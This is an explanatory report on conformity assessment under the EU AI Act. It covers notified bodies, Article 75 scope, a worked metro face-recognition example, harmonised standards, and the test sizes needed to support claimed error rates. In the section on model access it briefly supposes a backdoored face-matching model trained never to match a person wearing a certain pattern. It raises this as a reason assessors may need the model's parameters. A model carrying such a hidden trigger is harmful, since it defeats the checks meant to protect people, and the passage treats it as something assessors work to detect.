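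Article 75(1) and Article 43 together determine which systems the procedure covers. Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are built into, online platforms or search engines that count as "very large" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

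Four exceptions apply to systems based on a provider's own model:

- systems related to products under Annex I
- critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide
- the administration of justice

The product exception has the largest effect, because it excludes medical devices, lifts and toys. Critical infrastructure and justice systems never require a notified body under Article 43 anyway. Of the remaining Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need outside assessment. For systems built on a provider's own model, Article 75(1e) therefore covers only remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and only if the provider has not used internal control.

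For example, a company might train a general-purpose model and use it in call-centre software that infers customers' moods from their voices. If the company has not fully applied the relevant standards, it must apply to the Commission for assessment. If an unrelated company builds the same software on the same model, it chooses its own notified body. If the model developer also built a CV-ranking tool on its model, the AI Office would supervise it, but the tool would need no outside assessment because employment systems use internal control.

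For AI systems on very large platforms, it does not matter who developed the model. Article 75(1e) would cover a video app's feature that infers viewers' emotions from their faces even if the platform had bought the model from another company. The four exceptions do not apply to systems on these platforms, so the provision, taken literally, could also cover diagnostic software built into a search engine if device law required an outside assessment. The legislature may not have considered such a case.

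The rule for police systems also conflicts with Article 75(1e). If a company builds face-recognition software for the police on its own general-purpose model, Article 43 makes the market surveillance authority the notified body, but Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible and requires the Commission to use a designated notified body. The police exception does not resolve the conflict, because it covers systems that the police provide, not those they buy. The recitals are clearer for EU institutions, because they leave such systems to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

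The category is therefore small. The AI Office's wider powers over general-purpose models come from a separate part of the Act.

### Supply in late 2026

NANDO, the Commission's public database, is the authoritative source for the number of notified bodies and lists the activities each body is approved for. News reports are less reliable because they often confuse accreditation with approval. For example, BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes the German testing company DEKRA as the first to certify high-risk biometric technology, but the article's key facts show only that DEKRA was the first body accredited for this work. Accreditation would shorten the objection period, but DEKRA could not issue a certificate under the Act until a member state had notified it.

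National authorities are part of the bottleneck. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, wrote that the Commission's list of national contacts, last updated on 7 September, still showed several member states with no designated authority and more that had made a choice but were waiting for final sign-off. The list covers market surveillance as well as notification, so it does not show exactly how many countries lack a notifying authority. The AI Office had already anticipated gaps when it requested members for a working group of notifying authorities. In that request, *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, it advised countries that had not finished designating their authorities to send provisional representatives.

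When a member state has no authority in place, assessors are hindered more than providers. A provider there can hire a notified body from elsewhere in the Union, but an assessor must apply in the country where it is established or set up a company in another member state, at some cost. Assessors in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein face a different delay. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Act was still under scrutiny in June 2026 for incorporation into the agreement that extends single-market law to those countries.

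Germany's upper house cleared the way for the country's implementing law, KI-MIG, in July 2026. According to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026), the law concentrates market surveillance of AI at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Approving assessors is a separate task, for which Germany had planned to use its existing sector authorities. Before the new law, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explained that these authorities would take on the AI Act's tasks unless the government or legislature decided otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur itself, for example, would handle assessors of radio equipment. That plan fits the 2026 amendment, which makes the product-law authority responsible for single applications by default. It is less helpful for biometric systems, which have no existing product authority.

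TÜV-Verband welcomed the centralisation and called for Germany to build up effective market supervision quickly. The delays that led the legislature to postpone the high-risk requirements also affect assessors directly. They cannot apply to become notified bodies until there is an authority to apply to, and they have to develop their own methods for judging requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy while standards are missing.

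Uncertain demand is probably as big a problem. An assessor has to hire specialists, buy insurance and pay for accreditation before it earns anything from AI certificates. Its market for biometric systems could shrink as soon as harmonised standards appear. Medical devices offer steadier work, but if the pending revision moves them to Section B, device assessors will no longer need an AI Act designation to certify them. Businesses might reasonably wait, which would leave providers with few assessors to choose from when the requirements take effect.

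An assessor without accreditation can start work by 2 December 2027 only if its national authority notifies it by about 2 October. But providers of new biometric systems that need outside assessment must already have their certificates by 2 December to start selling that day, so the first notified bodies need approval months earlier.

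## How a notified body assesses a system and follows it after certification

Annex VII of the Act governs assessment by a notified body. The body audits the provider's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its systems. It also examines the technical documentation for the system the provider wants to sell. If both are satisfactory, the body issues a certificate and then keeps checking that the provider follows its procedures. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VII largely mirrors Module H1 of the EU's 2008 product framework.

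In a hypothetical example, a metro operator that carries 300,000 passengers a day has banned 400 people for assaulting staff or other passengers, and wants software that recognises them at station entrances. Cameras photograph each face, a face-matching model turns the image into a list of numbers, and the software compares that list with those stored for the 400 banned people. If two lists are similar enough, a member of staff gets an alert and compares the pictures before approaching anyone. The software's provider bought the model from a supplier and built the rest itself.

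No harmonised standards or common specifications are available, so the provider needs a notified body. The provider chooses the Lisbon testing company, which is now approved for remote identification and conventional image systems. In this example, data protection law and national law allow the operator to use face recognition in this way, but a certificate would not establish that.

### The two applications

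The provider files one application for its quality management system and another for the face-recognition system. The first lists every AI system that the same procedures cover and includes the technical documentation for each. It also describes the procedures and explains how the provider keeps them effective. The second contains the technical documentation for the face-recognition system. In both, the provider declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This stops it from hiring two assessors at once and using the more lenient result.

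The first application can be larger than a provider expects. If the provider develops four AI systems under the same procedures, Annex VII, read literally, requires four sets of documentation, even if only one system needs a certificate.

The Lisbon company first has to check that its approval covers the system. It may also turn down a weak application early. According to a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), assessors of medical devices often reject an application when they can see that the product will fail, and wait for the manufacturer to correct the initial faults.

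Smaller companies can submit the technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to create and notified bodies must accept.

### Auditing the provider's procedures

The assessor decides whether the provider's quality management system satisfies Article 17 of the Act. AESIA counts 13 elements in that article, including how the provider manages data, tests its systems, reports serious incidents and assigns responsibility to its staff.

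A good auditor traces real cases to check whether the provider follows its written procedures. Suppose an update once made the software miss people wearing glasses. The auditor can ask when the provider noticed, who withdrew the update, and whether anyone has since improved the test that failed to catch the fault. If there are no records, the provider probably doesn't follow the procedure.

The assessor sends the provider a decision with reasons. Article 17 lets small companies apply its elements in proportion to their size, but with the same rigour. One employee may therefore hold several responsibilities, but the company must still keep its test records.

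A company with good procedures can still build a poor face-recognition system and document its faults accurately, so Annex VII also requires the notified body to examine the system's technical documentation.

### Examining the technical documentation

Annex IV of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the amended text, lists what the file must contain. For the metro system, this includes:

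- the intended purpose, the version and the instructions for staff
- the design, including the bought-in model and how the provider adapted it
- the origin of the data, and how people labelled and cleaned it
- the test methods, with dated and signed reports
- the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups of people
- the risks, human oversight and cybersecurity measures
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale

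The assessor has to decide whether this evidence shows that the system meets each requirement. What counts as accurate enough depends largely on standards and measurements.

The file may not match the sales material. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider writes in both. If the provider promises in a brochure that stations can search for "any person of interest", tests with a list of 400 banned people are not enough. A list ten times as long requires ten times as many comparisons for each passenger, which creates more chances of a false match. The file may also describe an older version than the one on sale, or give few details of the bought-in model because the provider never received them.

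Annex IV also requires a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, which the provider can properly sign only after the assessment. Presumably the assessor will accept a draft.

### Access to the data

Where relevant, the provider must give the notified body full access to the data used to train, validate and test the system, but only as far as the body needs it for its task. Access can be remote, with security safeguards, so the Lisbon company can examine photographs on the provider's servers without taking copies.

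The assessor can check whether people in the test photographs also appear in the training photographs, which would make the system look more accurate than it is. It can also check whether the images resemble those from a metro entrance, where people look down at their phones and the light is poor. The second check matters legally because Article 42 presumes that a system meets the Act's requirement for data to suit the setting in which it will be used if its training and test data reflect that setting.

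The supplier, not the provider, holds the photographs used to train the model. Annex VII entitles the notified body to access them but does not specify how to obtain data from a third company. The provider needs to secure that access in its contract with the supplier, or the notified body may be unable to reach a conclusion.

### Further tests

The notified body can ask for more evidence or require the provider to run more tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

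Suppose the provider checked 3,000 volunteers against the ban list and had no false alerts. A system that wrongly flags one passenger in 1,000 would still produce no false alerts in a test of that size about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000). At 300,000 passengers a day, the same system would produce about 300 false alerts a day. The assessor would therefore have good reason to require a larger test, with enough people from each group to reveal differences between the groups.

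An assessor may also want to know how staff handle the alerts. If they get hundreds a shift, they may stop comparing the pictures carefully, and the human oversight described in the documentation will not happen in practice. A laboratory test of the software would not show this, so the assessor could ask for a trial with real staff.

The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave the assessor to decide how much to test. Extra tests cost the provider money and delay the sale, so a notified body that wants to keep its client has a reason to accept too little testing.

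### Access to the model and its parameters

The parameters are the numbers a model learns during training and then uses to produce its outputs. A notified body can get access to them, and to the model, only if four conditions hold:

- It needs the access to judge whether the system meets the requirements.
- It has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking.
- Those means have proved insufficient.
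- It has made a request with reasons.

Intellectual property and trade secret law continue to apply to any access it gets.

A hidden trigger might satisfy these conditions. Somebody could have trained the model never to match a person wearing a certain pattern, and testers cannot try every pattern. Examining the parameters might help, but it would not reliably find the trigger. The assessor does not need the parameters to check that the provider is selling the same model the assessor tested. It can compare digital fingerprints of the two files, which reveal any difference without disclosing the contents.

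Annex VII does not specify who decides whether other means of verifying conformity are exhausted. If the provider disagrees with the assessor, the assessor's practical remedy is to refuse the certificate. The provider may also be unable to give access to the model because the supplier controls it.

Strict conditions can be justified, since anyone who obtains the parameters can copy the product or look for inputs that make it produce wrong results. But it is odd that an assessor can see thousands of photographs of real people as soon as they are relevant, yet must try every other method before seeing the model. Trying those methods also takes time and money, which makes a paid assessor less likely to ask for the model.

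### The certificate, refusal and appeal

If the system meets the requirements, the Lisbon company issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate names the provider, identifies the system and sets out the conclusions and any conditions, such as a limit of 1,000 people on the ban list. The certificate and its annexes must contain enough information for others to evaluate the system's compliance and, where applicable, control it in use.

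A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system such as this one, and up to five for an Annex I system. The provider can ask to extend it by up to the same length each time, after a reassessment.

If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the reasons must explain what was wrong with the data, and the model must be retrained before the provider applies again. The metro provider would depend on its supplier for the retraining. AESIA advises that a provider cannot reapply after any refusal unless it has changed the system or the documentation.

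If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. Its response must be proportionate. If the fault affects only one type of camera, for instance, excluding that camera may be enough. Providers must be able to appeal a notified body's decisions, but Article 44 does not specify who hears the appeal.

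Article 45 makes it harder for a provider to look for a more lenient assessor after a refusal. The Lisbon company must tell its notifying authority and the other notified bodies about certificates and quality management approvals that it has refused, suspended or withdrawn. It must tell the other bodies about those it has issued only if they ask. The article does not expressly mention applications that a provider withdraws before the decision, so a provider that expects to fail might be able to avoid a recorded refusal by withdrawing its application.

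### The provider's declaration

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the system, the notified body, the procedure and the certificate, and lists any standards the provider used. Because the metro system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with data protection law, but the notified body does not certify that statement.

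The provider must keep the declaration up to date and hold it for authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market. If several EU laws require a declaration, one document covers them all. Software supplied digitally can carry a digital CE marking if users can easily reach it through the interface. Before the sale, the provider also registers the system in an EU database and includes a copy of the certificate.

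### Internal control, and the new rules for products

Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring after sale match that documentation. AESIA advises providers to record how they checked each requirement, including any tests, so that a market surveillance authority can review the work. According to the German engineering association VDE, a forthcoming European standard, prEN 18285, will provide a framework for conformity assessment.

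For products under Section A of Annex I, the product law determines the main procedure, but parts of Annex VII also apply. A comparison of the old and new wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the original Act already applied the rules on documentation, data, tests and model access, and the rule on retraining after a data failure. The 2026 amendment added point 3, on auditing the quality management system, and point 5, on surveillance.

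| | Internal control | Notified body under Annex VII | Annex I, Section A product with a notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Provider checks it | Notified body audits it | Notified body audits it, since the amendment |
| Data and further tests | Provider decides what to examine | Notified body has access and can require or run tests | Same powers as under Annex VII |
| Model parameters | No outside access before sale | Access as a last resort | Access as a last resort |
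| Result | Provider's declaration | Certificate, then declaration | Result under the product law, then one declaration |
| After sale | Provider monitors the system | Provider monitors; notified body also audits | Provider monitors; notified body also audits, since the amendment |
| First decision on changes | Provider | Notified body | Depends on the product law |

The European Union called the change to Article 43(3) a technical correction that aligns the assessment with the provider's existing duties. It also clarified that a manufacturer can include the AI procedures in the quality management system that product law already requires.

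The change still matters in practice. Jacobs and colleagues, who analysed the text before the amendment, questioned whether several of the product-law procedures suit AI. For example, examining one specimen may work for a steel part but reveals little about how a company will retrain its software. Auditing the company's procedures partly addresses that objection. But the new wording is hard to apply where a manufacturer may lawfully assess its own product, as some toymakers can, because there is no notified body to carry out the audit.

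### Cost and duration

BSI's web page *AI Notified Body Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* (2025) lists prices for assessments under Annex VII, including €2,390 a day for auditing the quality management system. These were planned prices, since BSI was still working towards approval, according to the page. BSI sets the number of days, in half-day steps, when the provider applies, based on factors such as staff size, sites, AI systems, sensitive uses and contracts with other companies. A ten-day audit, for example, would cost €23,900. Examining the technical documentation is a separate task, and the provider also has to pay for its own preparation and any extra tests.

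Older estimates tried to measure the cost of the whole law as proposed in 2021. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported that researchers from CEPS, ICF and Wavestone had put the cost of compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs. That percentage is not the price of a certificate and cannot be used to budget for one system.

A dispute the same year showed how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation included in his estimate the cost of setting up a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one. Either assumption can be right, depending on the company. A medical device manufacturer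 can adapt existing procedures, but a new face-recognition company may have to start from nothing, and setting up the system could easily cost it more than the audit.

No record exists yet of how long an Annex VII assessment takes. AESIA reports that medical devices in Spain have taken an average of about 6 to 12 months from application to approval, and that the average is now reaching 18 months under the newer device rules. Assessing a metro system could take less time because it needs no medical evidence, or more because AI assessors lack the established methods that device assessors have. If the metro assessment took 12 months, the provider would need to apply by 2 December 2026 to sell on the first day the requirements apply.

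### Surveillance after certification

The notified body must audit the provider periodically to check that it still follows the approved procedures, and must give the provider a report on each audit. The provider must let auditors into the places where it designs, develops and tests its systems. During an audit, the notified body can also retest a certified system.

For the metro system, an auditor might compare this year's false alerts with the figures in the certified file. A rise could mean that the cameras have aged, passengers have changed, or the operator has added poor photographs to the ban list. The auditor can then check whether the provider noticed the rise and acted on it.

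Annex VII sets no audit frequency and does not expressly provide for unannounced visits. AESIA describes a stricter regime for medical devices, with annual audits and unannounced inspections. Notified bodies for AI could adopt similar intervals, but a provider might prefer one that visits less often. The notified bodies' coordination group could reduce this problem by agreeing on a minimum audit frequency.

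### Changes that need approval

The provider must tell the notified body before it changes its approved quality management system or adds an AI system to the list the approval covers. The body decides whether the approval still holds or a reassessment is needed.

The provider must also report any change to the certified system that could affect its compliance or its intended purpose. For example, it must report a new method of detecting faces in a crowd, but not a new colour for the alert button. The notified body then decides whether to approve the change in a supplement to the certificate or to require a new assessment. A supplement is valid only as long as the certificate. If the provider discovers that such a change has already happened, it must report that too.

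A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the body assessed the system. AESIA gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example. The rule applies even if the provider sells no further copies and the metro operator keeps using the modified system.

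If the operator also wants to search for missing children, the software may stay the same, but its purpose changes, and so do the consequences of errors. The system was tested on photographs of adults, and children's faces change quickly. If the provider makes this change, it needs a new assessment. If the operator makes it without the provider, the operator becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known faults and give technical access for testing.

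Whether a change requires a new assessment depends largely on what it means for the change to "affect" compliance. If the term is read broadly, an improvement in accuracy would count, and providers might delay useful updates to avoid a new assessment. Under a narrow reading, providers could decide that their own changes are harmless, especially under internal control, where no outside body reviews that judgement before release. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

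### Learning within limits fixed in advance

Some systems continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

The metro software could, for example, adjust its alert threshold, which is how similar two faces must be before it sends an alert. Staff mark each alert as right or wrong, and the software uses these marks to move the threshold for each camera between 0.80 and 0.90. The file would set out this range, the test after each adjustment, and a rule for returning to the previous setting if errors increase. The assessor should test the system at both ends of the range. Moving the threshold to 0.85 would then need no new approval, but moving it to 0.70 would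 fall outside the plan.

This arrangement works only if the limits are specific. A promise to "improve the model regularly" would allow almost any change, and the assessor would have nothing to test. Even narrow limits leave some risks. If staff more readily confirm false alerts about passengers from one ethnic group, the software will learn from their mistakes while its threshold stays within the approved range.

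The Act's explicit exemption covers only systems that continue to learn. However, its definition of substantial modification excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, for fixed systems as well. A provider of a fixed system can therefore reasonably ask the assessor to approve a planned update in advance.

### Older systems with an unchanged design

Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Under the original Act's recitals, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

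That comparison is imperfect because an older system never had an initial assessment, so its provider has no approved plan for changes. An update that a certified competitor could make freely might therefore end the system's exemption. The provider would then have to meet all the requirements, including certification.

This gives companies a reason not to update old software, even when a new version would make fewer mistakes. A security fix that leaves face matching unchanged should normally be safe, but a newly trained model probably would not be. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities may also apply to a city-run metro.

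### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the metro system has been certified for a year and uses the face-matching model through the supplier's online service. The supplier announces that it will replace version 2 with version 3 in 90 days and then switch version 2 off. It reports that version 3 is more accurate.

The provider tests the new version. With version 2, about one passenger in 10,000 caused a false alert, whatever group they belonged to. With version 3, the rate is one in 25,000 for most passengers but one in 3,000 for a minority that makes up a tenth of all passengers.

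| False alerts a day | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (270,000 passengers) | 27 | about 11 |
| Minority (30,000 passengers) | 3 | 10 |
| All passengers | 30 | about 21 |

The total falls by almost a third, so the supplier's claim is true. But false alerts for the minority more than triple, which is directly relevant to the requirements for accuracy and for checking data for bias. The provider must tell the Lisbon company before it makes the change. Unless the original file described this planned replacement in detail, the company should treat it as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. The company could probably reuse its findings on parts that have not changed, such as the alert screen.

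A well-prepared provider might have written a replacement procedure into the original file, with fixed tests and a maximum error rate for each group. Version 3 would fail such a test. Even if it passed, an assessor probably cannot approve in advance a model that another company has not yet built. It would be safer to approve a good replacement in a supplement, after reviewing the test results.

The new assessment also requires information from the supplier. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the two companies, which should therefore cover advance notice of new versions, details of the training data, and access for the notified body. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. However, a provider that has its own copy of an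 open-source model can usually keep using the old version.

The 2026 amendment added breaches of this duty to the offences that can lead to fines. But it refers to "providers and operators", and the Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. A company that supplies only a specialised face-matching model could argue that it is neither a provider nor an operator. An authority could answer that the company's online service is an AI system because it receives images and infers matches. Until this is settled, a provider that uses the model in its own system would be unwise to rely on the threat of a fine.

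If the supplier switches versions without telling anyone, Article 25(1), read literally, would make it responsible for the metro system, because any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. The company that sold the system would stop being its provider. An authority might hesitate to accept this, since that company chose an online model it could not control. Either way, the company must report the change to the notified body once it finds out.

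If the supplier built version 3 on a general-purpose model, the provider may also have to find another body with the right code, because the Lisbon company's approval for conventional image systems will no longer be enough.

The most urgent problem is that the supplier will withdraw the old model in 90 days, while a new assessment could take many months. The operator cannot lawfully run the modified system in the meantime, even though it already owns the system. The provider can negotiate to keep version 2 running, install a different model that also needs approval, or switch the system off. It would have done better to make the supplier promise, before the first sale, to maintain each certified version until a notified body had approved its replacement.

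## The standards and measurements behind a certificate

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Before the Lisbon company can check the metro's face-recognition software against that requirement, somebody has to decide which errors to count, how to measure them and how many to allow. Harmonised standards can set the method of measurement for a whole class of systems. It is harder to settle whether they should also set the acceptable number of errors, especially when the errors affect people's rights.

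### From a legal phrase to a number

Face-recognition software that checks passengers against a ban list can wrongly match an innocent passenger or miss a banned one. Raising the alert threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses, so neither error rate means much without the other. A standard can define both rates, prescribe how to recruit and photograph test participants, and require the provider to report how uncertain the results are.

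The provider then replaces "appropriate" with specific limits for its own product, such as "at most one false alert per 10,000 passengers, with at least 90% of banned people recognised". It runs the tests and, as Article 15 requires, declares the accuracy in the instructions for use. The assessor can check whether the provider had good reasons for its limits, followed the method and got results that support the declared figures.

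The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a project page from the German standards body. One provider could accept a false alert for every 1,000 passengers and a competitor one for every 100,000, and both could follow the standard if they justified their choices. A general standard could hardly set the levels itself, since it has to cover hiring tools and lift controllers as well as cameras. ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer set the limits, but many devices, unlike most high-risk AI systems so far, have their own standards that narrow the choice.

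### How a draft gains legal effect

The Commission asked CEN, which covers most fields, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering, to develop standards for high-risk AI. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts who write its drafts.

The first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament. That October, their technical boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

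A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national members then vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the approved text. Providers can then buy and use the standard, but it gives them a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and published its reference in the Official Journal.

The European Commission reviews each standard using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, according to its reply of 12 February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. Seven Commission officials also follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers. When the Commission tried the checklist on all the drafts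 in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

The draft on risk management will be a difficult case for this checklist. If each provider sets its own limits, the standard leaves a very large choice open, even though providers must justify the limits they set.

After citation, the European Parliament can object to a standard, as member states can.

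### The state of the main standards

By late October 2026 the Commission had cited one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, and the others were still in development. A 2025 fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, matches several drafts to the Act's requirements, and the site's 2026 list gives later titles and numbers. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | State in late October 2026 |
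|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited, applicable since 14 October |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent to public enquiry in May |
| Quality and governance of data (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts |
| Accuracy of computer vision (Article 15) | prEN 18281 | Draft |
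| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | Draft |

Part numbers in older guides can be out of date. In 2025, part 2 of prEN 18229 was the general draft on accuracy and robustness, but on the 2026 list part 2 covers transparency.

EN 18286 took about three months from adoption on 12 July to legal effect on 14 October. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by early September 2027 for providers to rely on them when the Annex III requirements start on 2 December. Meeting that deadline would still leave providers little time to adapt their products. The Commission may also need longer than three months if it has to review several technical standards at once.

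Manufacturers of products under Annex I will probably wait longer for standards that suit them. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union called on the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. The new standards are to build on cited standards from both fields, so CEN and CENELEC can't finish them before the AI standards.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements.

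### What the citation of EN 18286 changes

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026, though some accounts say October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement of 30 July, correctly called it a harmonised standard, a term that covers any European standard written at the Commission's request. However, providers could not yet claim the presumption of conformity. The Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), a policy tracker entry. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement of the citation to 19 October.

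The standard covers how a provider governs, documents and controls its work on AI systems throughout their life. If the metro provider follows it, the provider is presumed to comply with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. An auditor can still refuse approval after finding that nobody investigated a faulty update.

EN 18286 does not set an error rate for any system. It also does not entitle a biometric provider to choose internal control, because that choice depends on standards covering the requirements for the system itself in Articles 8 to 15. The metro provider therefore still needs a notified body.

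The legal wording also leaves it slightly unclear whether EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. In its revised request to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission described the presumption under Article 40 as covering only Articles 9 to 15. But the 2026 amendment's recitals refer to standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations", and the Commission has assessed another standard for this purpose under Article 17. An authority would probably accept the presumption for EN 18286, though no court has ruled on it yet.

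### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The Commission examined whether following the standard could satisfy Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because its objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's.

ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the difference had already caused trouble for drafters of the European standards, and the Commission planned to clarify the definition in its revised request.

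Suppose a company sells a CV-ranking tool that underrates older applicants. It could record this as a risk of lawsuits and lost customers, and buy insurance. That would protect the company, but the applicants would still lose the same jobs. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of how a system affects individuals and society. But the company sets the objectives of its own management system, whereas under Article 17 the objective is compliance with the Act.

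A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 can keep much of its document control, staff training and internal auditing, and add what the Act requires, such as a strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities. A private certificate for EN 18286 would not replace the notified body's decision, because the presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, whether or not the company is certified.

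### Common specifications as the fallback

Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own technical rules for high-risk systems, called common specifications, if the standards bodies reject its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. It can do so only if there is no cited standard for the requirement in question and none is expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but they are closer to binding because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the common specifications for that requirement.

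CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines twice, so the Commission could probably argue that it may adopt common specifications. It would find it harder to claim that no standard is expected while JTC 21 is finishing its drafts. In its February reply, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if finished standards failed its review.

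Guidance would be quicker and would help providers prepare, but it carries no presumption of conformity and would not let biometric providers choose internal control.

### How many trials a low error rate needs

Suppose a standard specifies how to measure false alerts, and the metro provider promises fewer than one per 10,000 passengers. The assessor then has to know how large a test must be to support that claim.

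If a system errs in a proportion p of cases, its chance of completing n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%, since any higher error rate would make an error-free result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An error-free test of 3,000 volunteers therefore supports only a claim of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 trials without an error.

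Even a very good system may make an error in a test of that size, and each one raises the number of trials required:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |

The provider should fix the number of trials in advance. If it can keep testing until the figures look good, the confidence level no longer holds.

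The test must be much larger if error rates may differ between groups. If a minority makes up a tenth of 30,000 randomly chosen participants, its 3,000 members are enough to show an error rate below one in 1,000 for that minority, but not below one in 10,000. To show the lower rate, the provider needs 30,000 error-free trials for each group that the assessor wants to examine separately, or 120,000 for four groups. If the assessor wants 95% confidence that the bounds for ten groups all hold at once, a simple correction raises the figure to about 53,000 per group, or 530,000 in total.

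These numbers also assume that trials are independent. Ten photographs of one person don't provide ten independent trials, because software that gets a face wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Laboratories can increase the number of trials by comparing every participant with every other, which gives almost 4.5 million pairs from 3,000 people. But each face then appears in 2,999 pairs, so a few unusual faces can distort the result.

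A small provider may not be able to afford such tests. The assessor could accept a weaker claim before the sale and make closer monitoring a condition of the certificate. With 300,000 passengers a day, the metro would soon collect more trials than any laboratory could, and staff would notice most false alerts when they compared the pictures. They would not notice a banned person the software missed, so monitoring cannot replace a test in which volunteers on a trial list walk past the cameras.

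For other high-risk systems, even the right answer is uncertain. Whether a photograph shows a banned person has a definite answer, but a company never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. More trials do not help, because nobody knows which rejections to count as errors.

### How a long watchlist multiplies errors

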